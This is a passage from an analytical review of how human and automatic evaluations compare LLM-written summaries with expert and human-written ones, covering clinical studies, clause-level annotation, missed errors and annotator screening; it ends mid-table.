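The ratings showed no significant differences between the models' summaries and the experts', but a study with two documents and three raters was very unlikely to find any. When the raters scored answers to misleading questions about one of the documents, all three gave Claude's answers 2 points and the experts' answers 1, and the p-value was still 0.083. Lindskog and colleagues rightly warn that their result is not evidence of equivalence. One of their five rating categories, "quality of information", combines accuracy with comprehensiveness, so its scores do not distinguish errors from omissions. The experts and raters had all helped to develop the recommendations being summarised, so they too may have known things that were not in the text.

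### Possible harm

An omission may be trivial or dangerous, and a verdict of "worse" does not distinguish the two. Van Veen and colleagues therefore took 27 radiology reports and 44 progress notes for which physicians had preferred one summary on completeness or correctness. For each pair, they asked how serious the harm might be (none, mild or moderate, severe or death) and how likely it was if a clinic used the worse summary instead of the better one. The expert summaries scored 22% for extent of harm and 14% for likelihood, compared with 16% and 12% for GPT-4's.

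These percentages are out of all the samples, with pairs outside the follow-up counted as harmless, which is a doubtful assumption. A pair was supposed to enter the follow-up if one physician strongly preferred one summary, or if two slightly preferred it. Yet one radiologist's completeness scores averaged 3.6, with a standard deviation of 6.6. On an evenly spaced scale, this is possible only if the radiologist strongly preferred one summary for at least 40 of the 100 reports, well above the 27 in the follow-up. Either the rule was stricter than described or some qualifying pairs were left out. If pairs were left out, the true figures could be higher for both the model and the experts. The follow-up is still unusual in asking about consequences. However, a difference of two points in likelihood is too small to support claiming that the model is safer.

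### Automatic metrics when the reference is the rival

Van Veen and colleagues also compared the physicians' scores with four automatic metrics of how closely GPT-4's summary resembled the expert's. Two of these, ROUGE-L and BERTScore, were described earlier. BLEU counts shared word sequences, and MEDCON counts shared medical concepts.

That is a problem because the physicians are also judging the expert's summary. If the expert writes "left" by mistake and GPT-4 correctly writes "right", the metrics give GPT-4 a lower score. Van Veen and colleagues therefore used only the strength of the physicians' preference, not its direction. They expected scores near zero when the two summaries were similar and strong preferences, in either direction, when they differed.

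The correlations were only about 0.2. BLEU was most closely related to completeness, and BERTScore and MEDCON to correctness. The paper suggests choosing metrics on this basis when human evaluation is not feasible, but the analysis does not support that advice. Even if a metric had a perfect correlation of this kind, a developer could not use it to determine whether the new summary was much better or much worse than the expert's. In the study of Cochrane reviews, where the published conclusion served only as a reference, it was at least possible for the metrics to rank systems in the right order.

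### Objections from a 2025 review

Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues (2025) reviewed 30 studies in *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*. They begin by saying that the design and evaluation of Van Veen and colleagues' study call its conclusion into question. Most of their later points concern the whole field and apply to Van Veen and colleagues' study to varying degrees.

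Bednarczyk and colleagues' strongest objection is that the 30 studies cover a narrow range of data and tasks. Half used the same intensive-care data from one Boston hospital, and more than half summarised radiology reports. Only two tested a model on data from elsewhere. Van Veen and colleagues' progress notes come from the same Boston hospital, and two of their three tasks fit this pattern. Bednarczyk and colleagues also doubt whether hospitals need a program to write radiology impressions, and note that real clinical summaries often draw on many documents written over a long period. A model that does well on one short report may do much worse on a patient's full record.

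They also argue that a summary can be judged only for a particular audience. An impression is mainly for the doctor who ordered the scan, but in this study radiologists decided which information was important, and a surgeon might have chosen differently.

The review cites a recommendation to test at least 130 documents, while Van Veen and colleagues used 100 per task. The smaller sample makes little difference to the completeness result. On progress notes, the 95% interval for the model's lead in completeness runs from about 1.6 to 3.6, entirely above zero, even after allowing for five physicians judging the same texts. For correctness on the same notes, the interval runs from about −0.3 to 1.1, so a larger sample would have helped show whether the model was better.

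The only criticism that names the study concerns privacy. Van Veen and colleagues sent hospital data to GPT-4 through Microsoft's cloud service, and Bednarczyk and colleagues point out that the data agreement prohibits sharing with outside AI services. This is serious for a hospital, but it doesn't affect which summaries were better. Bednarczyk and colleagues also credit the study as the only one of the 30 in their review to analyse risks to patients.

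Van Veen and colleagues had already conceded several of these points. They warned that notes from one centre might not represent those from others, that different specialists might want different summaries, and that GPT-4 might have seen some of the public datasets in training. They also called for studies in working clinics. These caveats reasonably answer a charge of carelessness, but the title's general claim about medical experts is still broader than the evidence.

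### A company's model against GPT-4o

Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, tried to avoid test data the models might already have seen by having doctors write 500 new cases, about a quarter of them for summarisation. They used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that is also out of date, as the baseline and compared it with a much smaller medical model. John Snow Labs built the smaller model, ran the study and employs its authors.

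On factuality, the physicians preferred the company's model 47% of the time and GPT-4o 25% of the time, and judged the two equal in 22% of cases. They also preferred the company's model on clinical relevance (48% to 25%) and conciseness (42% to 25%). The abstract says the model was preferred "45% to 92% more often". The 92% comes from the clinical relevance result, where 48 divided by 25 is 1.92, and the net win rate for the same result is 23 points. No expert wrote a summary for comparison, so even a large win would not show that the model matched a doctor.

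Physicians who did not pick a winner could answer "neutral", meaning that the summaries were about equally good, or "none", meaning that neither was good enough. Having both options separates ties between good summaries from ties between bad ones, but if both summaries are unacceptable and one is far worse, "none" does not record which. The 6% of factuality verdicts missing from the published split were presumably "none".

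Kocaman and colleagues told the physicians to judge factuality by checking answers against established medical knowledge and current guidelines, which differs somewhat from judging faithfulness to the source. A summary that corrected an outdated dose in the patient's notes without saying so could therefore do better on factuality, although it would be unfaithful to the notes.

Physicians agreed least on factuality, the dimension that matters most for patient safety. When they compared the company's model with GPT-4o, the intraclass correlation for a single physician was between −0.10 and 0.14, depending on the version of the measure. Yet when the physicians repeated their judgments two weeks later, they gave the same answer about 83% of the time. That is far more consistent than guessing would be, so it is more likely that each physician applied a fairly steady standard that differed from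 the others'.

If the factuality result rests on about 125 judgments, one for each summarisation case, it amounts to roughly 59 wins and 31 losses, a gap that would rarely arise by chance. The panel's independence is a greater concern. Its three physicians also prepared the test cases, and Kocaman and colleagues describe them in one place as external hires with no prior exposure to the models and in another as employees of the company. The summaries were anonymous and in random order, which protects against open favouritism but not against cases that happen to suit the kind of text the company's model was trained on. Kocaman and colleagues suggest that training for brevity may explain the model's lead on conciseness, and they recommend independent evaluators for future studies.

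### What such studies should now disclose

In March 2026, Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues published a 24-item reporting checklist for studies of medical summarisation in *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*. They had examined 216 publications on medical language models and found that 98% did not refer to any reporting standard. The table applies the items that bear most directly on human judgments to the two main studies here.

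| Disclosure | Van Veen and colleagues | Kocaman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How experts wrote the reference summaries, and how far they agreed | Origin given for each task, agreement mentioned only for patient questions | No reference summaries |
| At least two independent experts for each review | Five per pair, all co-authors | Three physicians hired by the company |
| Blinding and random order | Yes | Yes |
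| Agreement between raters | Given by task and question | Given, and weakest on factuality |
| Checks for invented information | Three types of error counted | No separate count |
| Sample size justified by a power calculation | No | No |

The checklist also requires the full wording of prompts, results for each quality with confidence intervals, and an account of how patient data were protected. That account would have revealed the privacy problem. The requirement for reference summaries is particularly useful when an expert provides the baseline, because beating a hurried note is weaker evidence of a model's quality than beating a carefully reviewed summary.

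All 11 specialists who agreed on the checklist work in one country, and Khoruzhaya and colleagues had not yet tested it on published papers. The checklist has no item for the number of ties, which readers would need to interpret Van Veen and colleagues' 45%. It also has no item for any connection between the raters and the company that built the model, which readers would need to know about to decide how much weight to give a result of 47% to 25%.

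## Errors that whole-summary judgments miss

The radiology impressions that the physicians compared were about 45 tokens long, so one verdict on correctness covered only a few statements. A summary of a research paper or short story can run to 200 words and make twenty or more statements, any of which could be wrong. Krishna and colleagues surveyed 162 papers from 2018 to 2022 on summaries of at least 150 words. Only 44 of them had people evaluate the long summaries. Of these, 24 had annotators rate the whole summary, 13 had them choose between two whole summaries, and six collected judgments on smaller parts, such as sentences. Only 12 of the 44 reported how much the annotators agreed, and only two released the judgments.

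### Clause by clause or all at once

Krishna and colleagues tried both approaches on the same 120 summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical papers. Three people rated each summary as a whole. Three others checked it clause by clause, with the share of supported clauses as its score. Clause checking produced closer agreement on average, but the gain varied with the type of summary. The table gives the average standard deviation of the annotators' scores on a 100-point scale:

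| Summaries | Whole summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical papers, copying restricted | 11.7 | 9.3 |

In the last row, the programs could not copy six consecutive words from the paper. The gain was smallest there, perhaps because reworded clauses are harder to check.

Much of the improvement is expected from averaging. All three annotators agreed on 82% of the story clauses and split two to one on the rest, so any two of them disagreed on about 12%. That gives a standard deviation of about 24 points on a single clause. If the disagreements fall at random across a summary of 20 clauses, they partly cancel out, and the standard deviation of the overall score drops to between 5 and 6 points, close to the observed 6.8. Averaging makes the scores steadier, but it doesn't show that the annotators found more errors.

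A small spread can also be misleading, because annotators who gave every summary 80 would have no spread and would tell a developer nothing. Krishna and colleagues partly answer this objection with their finding that, on the biomedical papers, confidence intervals for how well automatic metrics matched the annotators were less than half as wide with clause scores as with whole-summary ratings. The two formats also ranked the systems in the same order, so whole-summary ratings were good enough for ranking here. Some of the difference in spread may come from the annotators instead of the format, since the clause checkers were a different group from the other raters and had passed a test on planted errors.

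Krishna and colleagues measured annotators' accuracy separately by mixing 50 unaltered clauses with 50 in which they had swapped a name or added a negation. Annotators judged 93% correctly, but they were checking one marked clause at a time, and a swapped name is a fairly crude error. The researchers did not run a similar test for whole-summary ratings, so the study cannot show how many errors that format misses.

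Highlighting the most relevant passages of the source did not help. Accuracy was 92% with highlights, and Fleiss' kappa fell from 0.71 to 0.64. In the FactCC study, by contrast, highlights had raised agreement on short news articles. Annotators explained that they had to read the whole document anyway, since they had to search the unhighlighted parts before they could call a clause unsupported.

Clause checking may cost little more than rating. Raters of biomedical paper summaries had about 35 minutes for three summaries of one paper, or about 12 minutes each. At the median of 41 seconds per clause, checking a 20-clause story summary takes about 14 minutes. The raters earned $20 an hour and the clause checkers about $16, so either method costs roughly $4 per annotator per summary. The comparison is rough because the documents differed and a few difficult clauses can take far longer than the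 median.

### One set of stories, three methods

Researchers need a second method to count the errors that the first one misses. In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) used three methods on the same material. They took 32 amateur short stories from Reddit, most of them less than a page long, and had GPT and Claude models of the time write three summaries of each. The 96 summaries averaged 139 words.

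The first group, three freelancers who had passed a short test, judged each sentence and explained any error they found. A summary counted as unfaithful if at least two of them rejected the same sentence. The second group, three of the paper's authors, whom the paper calls experts, judged each summary as a whole and discussed their disagreements until they all agreed. Before discussion, all three agreed on only 46% of the summaries, compared with the 25% expected if each had tossed a coin.

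In the third method, which the paper calls hybrid, GPT-4 listed possible inconsistencies between the story and the summary, and was not allowed to answer that there were none. Three new freelancers wrote why they agreed or disagreed with each suggestion, then judged the whole summary. The suggestions directed their attention to details they might have skipped, but could also persuade them of errors that did not exist. In one story, Margaret curses a man, and his daughter Hope suffers for it. GPT-4 suggested that the summary was wrong to call Hope a victim of the curse, and the freelancers agreed, although Hope complains in the story that Margaret cursed her to this life.

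The experts found 19 unfaithful summaries that the sentence-by-sentence annotators had passed, and missed 11 that the annotators had caught. Subbiah and colleagues therefore built an expanded set of labels. They accepted every summary that either the annotators or the experts had called unfaithful, and added those from the hybrid method whose errors held up when the authors reviewed them. The published percentages give these counts:

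| Method | Judged unfaithful | Kept in the expanded labels | Found by this method alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators, by sentence | 35 | 35 | 2 |
| Experts | 43 | 43 | 4 |
| Hybrid | 65 | 50 | 6 |
| Expanded labels | 60 | | |

The annotators had almost perfect agreement on individual sentences, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.85, yet they passed 25 of the 60 summaries that are unfaithful under the expanded labels. Annotators can therefore agree closely and still miss many errors.

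The overlap between methods also gives a rough estimate of how many unfaithful summaries everyone missed. The annotators caught 24 of the 43 that the experts found, or 56%. If they caught the same share of all unfaithful summaries, the 35 they found would put the total at about 63. The expanded labels contain 60, so only a few would be missing. The true number is probably higher, because both groups are likely to miss the same subtle errors.

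The expanded labels are not a neutral standard for comparing the three methods, because they include everything the annotators and experts flagged. Neither group can therefore have a false alarm, whereas the authors rejected 15 of the hybrid method's summaries. Some of the retained errors are minor. In one story a man turns down the heroine and his husband calls her a Karen, but the summary attributes both actions to the same man. Other errors matter more, such as a summary's description of a man who "dreams of finding love on Valentine's Day". The annotators accepted this, although he is luring his date home to eat her heart.

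For 33 of the summaries, Subbiah and colleagues also tried a yes-or-no judgment of each whole summary and two other kinds of help from a language model. Under the expanded labels, 25 of these summaries are unfaithful and 8 are faithful.

| Method | Unfaithful summaries found (of 25) | False alarms (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole summary, one critique by Claude | 9 | 3 |
| Whole summary, no help | 12 | 0 |
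| Sentence by sentence | 15 | 0 |
| Whole summary, one possible error argued both ways | 16 | 3 |
| Experts, after discussion | 18 | 0 |
| Hybrid, several possible errors | 21 | 1 |

Judging summaries sentence by sentence found three more unfaithful ones than judging them whole. This gain is small, and the way Subbiah and colleagues built the labels favours sentence-level judgment. Both formats missed at least ten unfaithful summaries.

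Help from a language model had very different effects depending on its form. Saunders and colleagues had found that labellers caught more flaws when they could read a model's criticisms, but here a single critique was worse than no help. In the paper's example, Claude correctly spots that a summary puts a character's decision too early, but then calls the error minor and the summary consistent overall, so a reader who trusts that conclusion will pass the summary.

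The choice of annotators mattered even more than the format. In an early trial of whole-summary judgments, Mechanical Turk workers called 97% of the summaries faithful, freelancers 64% and the authors 45%.

### The strict rule and the average

Most faithfulness benchmarks count a summary as unfaithful if even one sentence is unsupported. If each supported sentence scores 1 and each unsupported one 0, the summary's score is the minimum of its sentence scores. Suppose Rival A from the bridge story gave the correct length for the repairs, eight weeks. Only one of its three sentences, the one about the lorry, would then be wrong. Its minimum score would be 0, making it unfaithful, but because its mean would be 0.67, an annotator who goes by overall impression may well call it faithful.

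Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether the human labels on four benchmarks are more like the minimum or the mean of a summary's sentence scores. They had five open-weight language models judge every sentence of each summary, then correlated each model's minimum and mean with the benchmark's label for the whole summary. If people follow the strict rule and the model makes no mistakes, the minimum matches their labels perfectly and the mean does not.

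This result can reverse when the model makes mistakes, because one false alarm changes the minimum from 1 to 0 but lowers the mean much less. If a model misjudges 10% of sentences, it will pass all four sentences of a perfect summary only 66% of the time (0.9⁴), so the minimum is wrongly 0 for about a third of such summaries. The mean falls only to 0.9 on average. With enough false alarms, the mean correlates better with human labels even if every annotator is strict.

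Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated how high a model's error rate could be before this happened. The limit was 17.5% of sentences for AggreFact-CNN, which contains CNN/DailyMail summaries, and 32.2% for AggreFact-Other, a mixture of other material. To estimate the models' actual error rates, an annotator labelled every sentence of 25 summaries per benchmark. All the estimates were below the limits. The main text states that their 95% intervals were too, but in the appendix, the intervals for all five models on AggreFact-CNN extend past 17.5%, to between 22% and 26%. On AggreFact-Other, where the estimates are based on only 28 usable sentences, three of the five intervals cross the limit.

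In the calculation, no error rate below 50% reversed the result for the other two benchmarks. But the calculation assumes that errors occur independently across sentences and equally often in every summary. That cannot be true of HaluEval, where half the summaries are human-written references and the other half contain deliberate errors generated by ChatGPT.

| Benchmark | Sentences per summary | Models for which the mean matched better | Faithful-labelled summaries flagged by all five models | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
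|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3.3 | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 2.1 | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 8.5 | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 3.6 | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 (89%) |

The two benchmarks with unanimous results are the least informative about human annotators. HaluEval labels each summary by how its developers made it, so averaging by annotators could not have affected the labels. The reference summaries it labels faithful sometimes include stray links and teasers for other articles, which explains many of the sentences that the models flagged.

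AggreFact-Other consists largely of answers to questions. When the annotator labelled its sentences by hand, only 4% of the examples mixed supported and unsupported sentences. In the rest, the minimum and the mean are the same, so strict and averaging annotators would give identical labels. The language models labelled 47% of the examples as mixed, which suggests that the mean did better here mainly because it smoothed out their mistakes. For two of the models, the maximum, which counts a summary as faithful if any sentence is, matched the human labels better than the mean did. Hardly any annotator would follow that rule, so this also suggests that the mean's advantage came from the models' mistakes.

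AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm are fairer tests, and their results are divided. On AggreFact-CNN, the correlations for the minimum and the mean never differ by more than about 0.02, and the interval around each is several times wider than that. Most of the labels also come from annotators, such as those in CLIFF's error study, who marked individual errors instead of judging whole summaries. Zhang and colleagues reply that a small gap can hide a strong bias. In their simulation of this benchmark, the mean led by only 0.03 even when 60% of the labels came from averaging. So the test can neither establish the bias on these data nor rule it out.

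### Overlooked or forgiven

The manual check gives more direct evidence of wrong labels. An annotator examined sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries labelled faithful, and confirmed 61 of 78 as unfaithful. The samples were small. DiverSumm's 50% comes from ten sentences in six summaries, with a 95% interval of about 19% to 81%. The annotator, one of the authors, could not see the models' answers but was given only flagged sentences, and so could easily guess that each was suspect. Including some unflagged sentences would have made the check stronger.

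On AggreFact-CNN, only 2% of the summaries labelled faithful were suspect, so very few of them have confirmed errors of this kind. But the check finds only errors that all five models detect. In the random sample of 25 summaries, the annotator found both supported and unsupported sentences in 28%, while people had labelled only about a tenth of the CNN/DailyMail summaries in LLM-AggreFact unsupported. Either this annotator was stricter than the original annotators or the original labels miss many errors.

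Annotators who pass a summary with a confirmed error may have noticed the error and forgiven it because the rest was accurate, or they may have missed it. Zhang and colleagues' test cannot separate these explanations, because missed errors alone produce the same pattern. If annotators reject every summary in which they notice an error, but notice each error only 60% of the time, they will reject 60% of summaries with one error, 84% of those with two and 94% of those with three. Their labels will then follow the proportion of correct sentences even though nobody averaged across sentences. The *STORYSUMM* results make missed errors the more likely explanation, since its annotators had to judge every sentence and still passed errors that were obvious once someone pointed them out.

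Clearer instructions might stop annotators from forgiving an error, but they will not help annotators who never saw it. Judging smaller units helps annotators notice errors, but they still miss some. In a second test, Zhang and colleagues divided sentences that people had labelled faithful into about five claims each. They manually checked 20 sentences in which all five models rejected a claim, and confirmed an error in nine. In one, a resolution numbered 21-0386 had become 20-0386. In another, the summary called a vote unanimous, although the source reported only that "the ayes have it".

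### Why an averaging metric can win

If a benchmark's annotators pass some summaries that contain a single error, a metric that also passes them has an advantage. In a hypothetical set of 100 three-sentence summaries, 60 have no errors, 30 have one wrong sentence, and 10 have three wrong sentences. Annotators pass the 60 without errors and 20 of the 30 with one wrong sentence, and reject the rest.

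A checker that applies the strict rule without mistakes agrees with the annotators on 80 summaries, while one that passes any summary with mostly correct sentences agrees on 90, even though it misses 30 of the 40 unfaithful summaries. A developer who chose by agreement would therefore choose the worse checker.

Balanced accuracy, which LLM-AggreFact uses, gives some protection because rejected summaries count as much as accepted ones. On these numbers the strict checker scores 87.5 and the averaging one 75. But if the annotators had passed 27 of the 30 summaries with one error, the averaging checker would lead by 88 to 84. Benchmark scores in the high seventies therefore don't show how much of the remaining error comes from the checker and how much from the labels. In *STORYSUMM*, the best automatic method scored within two points of the experts against the annotators' labels, but about 20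 points below them against the expanded labels. Part of that gap arises because the expanded labels accept all the experts' verdicts.

### Sentences that need outside knowledge

Some disagreements between careful annotators come from differences in background knowledge. For example, a news report says that Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963, and a summary says that he won the Masters Tournament that year. A golf fan knows that the Masters winner receives a green jacket and sees no difference, but someone who does not follow golf finds no mention of a Masters win in the report.

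Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, created an "Out-Dependent" category for such cases, where the document implies a sentence only when combined with outside knowledge. A sentence that neither the document nor outside knowledge supports counts as fabricated. Another label covers sentences with more than one reasonable reading. Cao and Wang had already used a similar "world knowledge" category in CLIFF and were the first to do so, as far as Ding and colleagues know.

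Two graduate students applied the categories to 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries by models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. To use the new category, they had to cite a reliable web page that supplied the missing knowledge. On average across the models, about 8% of sentences fell into this category. About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful, so sentences that depend on the rule for outside knowledge can be as common as plain errors.

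Ding and colleagues argue that an unclear rule makes labels inconsistent, but they report no agreement coefficient with or without the new category. To see how large the effect could be, suppose that 6 of every 100 sentences are plainly unfaithful, 8 need outside knowledge and 86 are plainly supported, and that two annotators judge all the plain cases correctly. If the form allows only yes or no and the annotators guess independently on the 8, they will disagree on about 4 of them, and alpha will be 0.78. If one always accepts outside knowledge and the other never does, alpha will be 0.56. Alpha would rise to 1 if the instructions said whether to accept outside knowledge and both annotators followed them consistently, or if the form included a third category for these sentences.

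A third category could do no more than that, and it also creates a new boundary for annotators to disagree about. Suppose a summary of the bridge story says the closure lasted "most of the summer", while the article gives a starting date of 3 June and a length of eight weeks. One annotator will call this a simple inference from the dates, but another will object that the article never mentions summer and that June is winter in Australia. The category's main benefit may be that it records such disputes, which a yes or no judgment would hide, so that a developer can decide whether readers would mind.

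### What a tie on faithfulness can mean

None of these four papers tested better, tie or worse judgments, but annotators who compare two summaries have to find the same errors. Each row below describes two summaries of the bridge story that an annotator could mark as a tie on faithfulness.

| The two summaries | Why the annotator marks a tie | Actual difference |
|---|---|---|
| Both are accurate | Neither has an error | None |
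| Both give six weeks instead of eight | They share an error | None, but both are wrong |
| One gives the cost as £410,000, the other the closing date as 3 July | Each has one error | The wrong date does drivers more harm |
| One is accurate, the other has inspectors finding the cracks in May | The annotator overlooks the month | The first is more faithful |
| One is accurate, the other adds "most of the summer" | The annotator accepts the inference | Depends on the rule for outside knowledge |

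Annotators who only count errors will give a mistake in the cost the same weight as one in the date. Clause scores do the same, and Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that some clauses may matter more than others. CLIFF's judges had a better guideline, under which an invented event was worse than a wrong detail. Annotators who average across clauses, as clause scores do, may also prefer the longer of two summaries with the same error instead of calling a tie.

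Missed errors affect the results most. If annotators miss errors equally often in both systems' summaries, some wins and losses become ties. The net win rate shrinks towards zero, but the better system still tends to win. The sentence-by-sentence annotators in *STORYSUMM* caught 58% of unfaithful summaries. If annotators caught errors at that rate, a study would need about 1.7 times as many judgments to get as many decisive ones as it would if they caught every error.

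The result of a comparison can reverse if one system's errors are harder to see. Newer models may make such errors. Among the summaries that the *STORYSUMM* annotators judged unfaithful, all three annotators caught the error in 9 of 15 by older models but in only 5 of 20 by newer ones. The numbers are small and the stories differed, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Whole-summary judges in the same study caught 7 of the 10 unfaithful summaries that every main method found, and 5 of the 15 others. Suppose a new system removes 20 easy errors from the baseline's summaries of 100 articles, but adds hard ones to 30 other summaries. Annotators with those detection rates would report:

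| | Better | Tie | Worse | Net win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual difference | 20 | 50 | 30 | −10 |
| What annotators report | 14 | 76 | 10 | +4 |

The new system makes more errors but still appears to be an improvement. Readers might accept the exchange if the hard errors are trivial, as many in *STORYSUMM* were, but the developer would not know it had happened.

Agreement between annotators would not reveal the problem either. The three CLIFF judges agreed closely on CNN/DailyMail, where most of their verdicts on factual consistency were ties, but they would have agreed just as closely if they had all missed the same unmarked errors.

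Researchers can separate some of the meanings of a tie by asking annotators who mark one to quote the errors in each summary, or to state that there are none. The quotations would distinguish two accurate summaries from two faulty ones and let someone else compare how serious the errors are. Annotators can't quote errors they don't notice, so researchers would still need to test them with planted errors, including subtle ones.

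## Screened annotators and LLM judges on 2026 models

Planted errors show whether annotators read carefully. In a study published in June 2026, researchers instead selected annotators by their agreement with an expert. The selected annotators took part in a large test of the claim that language models now summarise at least as well as people do.

They drew 1,820 samples from five datasets. Each sample has a source and a summary written by a person:

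| Dataset | Source | Human summary | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSum | Chinese web novels | Editors' synopses | 300 |
| SciNews | Research papers | News articles for general readers | 300 |
| DiverseSumm | Several news articles on one event | One combined summary | 200 |
| VISTA | Videos of conference talks | Abstracts of the papers presented | 300 |
| EurLexSum | EU laws in 24 languages | Official summaries | 720 |

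GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 each summarised every source. Three annotators then judged each sample. They saw the source, the five model summaries and one summary written by a person, with the summaries in random order. They were not told that one was human-written. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 on informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked the six from worst to best.

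### One expert per dataset

Five experts, each with a doctorate in the field of one dataset, first scored 20 samples. Applicants from Prolific, a website for paid research participants, scored the same samples. Applicants passed if their scores correlated with the expert's at 0.65 or more on all four dimensions. Of 787 applicants, 167 passed.

This is a harder test than the three-summary screenings described earlier. With six summaries per sample, an applicant gives 120 scores on each dimension, so someone guessing would have almost no chance of passing. But the standard for each dataset is one expert's opinion, so on informativeness the test selects people who value the same content as that expert. It is also unclear how the test worked for the EU laws, where annotators had to be native speakers, since twenty samples can't cover 24 languages and the expert could use translation tools to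 read them.

The researchers kept checking annotators during the main task. They repeated 5% of the samples to see whether people gave consistent answers, and calculated alpha after every 20 samples. Whenever alpha fell below 0.70, they sent reminders. They dropped annotators from the final analysis if their scores correlated with the other annotators' at less than 0.60.

### Agreement after the dissenters had gone

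In the final data, alpha was between 0.70 and 0.84 on every dimension of every dataset. For informativeness, the lowest value was 0.75, more than twice the CLIFF judges' value. But the researchers calculated these figures after dropping the annotators who disagreed most, which can raise alpha even if everyone reads carefully.

Suppose ten annotators rate the informativeness of many local news summaries like those of the Harlow Bridge story. Eight care most about dates and detours, and two about costs. Scores correlate at 0.8 between annotators who share a view and at 0.2 between those who don't. Each of the eight has an average correlation of 0.67 with the other nine annotators, while each of the two has an average of 0.27. The rule drops the two, which raises the average correlation between annotators from 0.59 to 0.80 without changing any scores. Alpha would rise by about as much.

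The published alphas therefore measure agreement among people who passed two filters, and general readers would probably agree less. In *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References* (2023), expert annotators who compared pairs of summaries had an average agreement of only 0.044. Many of those pairs were close in quality, which lowers agreement in any study. The paper also warns that a more constrained procedure might produce "artificial" agreement that hides real differences in what people prefer.

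The June annotators also agreed more closely on informativeness than on faithfulness for four of the five datasets, the reverse of what happened in CLIFF. The highest alpha was for informativeness on the Chinese novels. A novel in that dataset can exceed 100,000 characters, which would take more than four hours to read at 400 characters a minute. Three careful readings of each of 300 novels of that length would take about 3,750 hours. There is no direct evidence that the annotators skimmed, but a high alpha cannot rule it out, because annotators who skimmed could still agree with one another, for instance by giving higher scores to synopses with more names and events.

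### Wins from an overall ranking

Human summaries won between 66% and 90% of their comparisons with the models. These win rates come from the overall rankings, with the human summary winning a comparison if the annotator ranked it above the model's summary. The researchers counted a tie as half a win for each side, but the instructions did not allow ties in the ranking, so this rule should not have applied. Each ranking also decides all five comparisons between the human summary and the models, so the comparisons are not independent. For example, an annotator who puts the human summary first adds five wins at once.

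Rating summaries as better, tied or worse on each dimension can give very different results from ranking them overall. Suppose a person and a model both summarise the bridge story accurately, but only the person mentions the detour. The person's summary is better on informativeness and tied on faithfulness, and it wins the overall ranking. If every article were like this, the human summaries would have an overall win rate of 100% and a net win rate of zero on faithfulness.

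A smaller medical study had a similar result. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026), specialists judged four summaries of the research on a clinical question, one by a fellow specialist and three by older models. The judges preferred the specialist's summary in 26 of 50 cases, about twice the number expected by chance. Yet its average correctness score was 9.14 out of 10, against 9.12 for the best model, Sonnet. The judges also correctly identified the specialist's summary in 32 of the 50 cases, so some may have favoured it because they recognised a colleague's work.

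In the June study's separate scores, human summaries were significantly ahead of those of all five models on both main dimensions, informativeness and faithfulness. Some models led on coherence. The researchers also calculated win rates on 120 samples, averaged over the five models. Human summaries had a win rate of 71% on informativeness, 68% on faithfulness, 49% on conciseness and 42% on coherence.

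Two summaries can get the same score on a dimension, so these win rates can include ties. If each tie counts as half a win, a win rate of 68% means a net win rate of 36 points. The human summaries could have reached 68% with 36% wins, 64% ties and no losses, in which case the models were never more faithful than the person. They could also have reached it with 68% wins and no ties, in which case the models were more faithful on 32% of the samples.

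The models also had a limit of 1,024 tokens per summary. The guidelines explained how to score truncated summaries, which suggests that the researchers expected the limit to cut some off. The limit could have made the models' summaries less informative, especially for long novels and laws.

### True facts that the source leaves out

Annotators first checked each claim against the source, but they could consult references such as Wikipedia for general knowledge assumed in the source. Faithfulness in this study is therefore closer to what CLIFF called factual consistency.

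The difference matters most for SciNews, where the human summaries are news articles about research papers and often add background that is true but absent from the paper. The researchers tested the effect with four automatic methods, all running on GPT-5.4, that split a summary into claims and check each one. When only the source counted as evidence, the human summaries in SciNews scored 0.689 and the models' summaries averaged 0.741. When the methods could also search the web, the human score recovered. On the other four datasets, the human summaries led by about 0.06 even without web search.

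Under a strict definition of faithfulness, human-written summaries would probably still lead on most of the datasets, but on SciNews that lead might disappear or reverse. The automatic scores can't settle this, because a program that handles reworded sentences badly would also give a low score to a journalist's explanation of a finding in everyday language.

### Why earlier studies favoured the models

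Three years earlier, *Summarization is (Almost) Dead* (Pu, Gao and Wan, 2023) reached the opposite conclusion. In each of five tasks, including news, dialogue and code, two graduate students compared every pair of summaries for each of 50 sources, judging overall quality. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all beat the human-written references on every task. Models have improved since then, so the preference for human summaries in 2026 must come from differences in what the two studies compared or how they compared it.

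One likely reason is the poor quality of the human summaries. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023; journal version 2024) had crowd workers rate the references in XSum and CNN/DailyMail alongside summaries by ten language models. On XSum, the references scored 0.37 for faithfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, while the best model, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, scored 0.97. The references were written as opening sentences for BBC stories or bullet points for the CNN and Daily Mail websites, not as summaries for a research dataset. Zhang and colleagues also paid freelance writers to summarise 100 of the articles. Annotators rated these summaries about as good as the model's, so most of the model's apparent lead had come from weak references.

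The June researchers also collected new human summaries, partly because the models might have seen the published ones in training. They had 81 Prolific workers write 120 summaries without AI. The table gives the human lead over the average of the five models, in points on the five-point scale, for the same 24 samples from each dataset:

| Dataset | Informativeness: published | Informativeness: new | Faithfulness: published | Faithfulness: new |
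|---|---|---|---|---|
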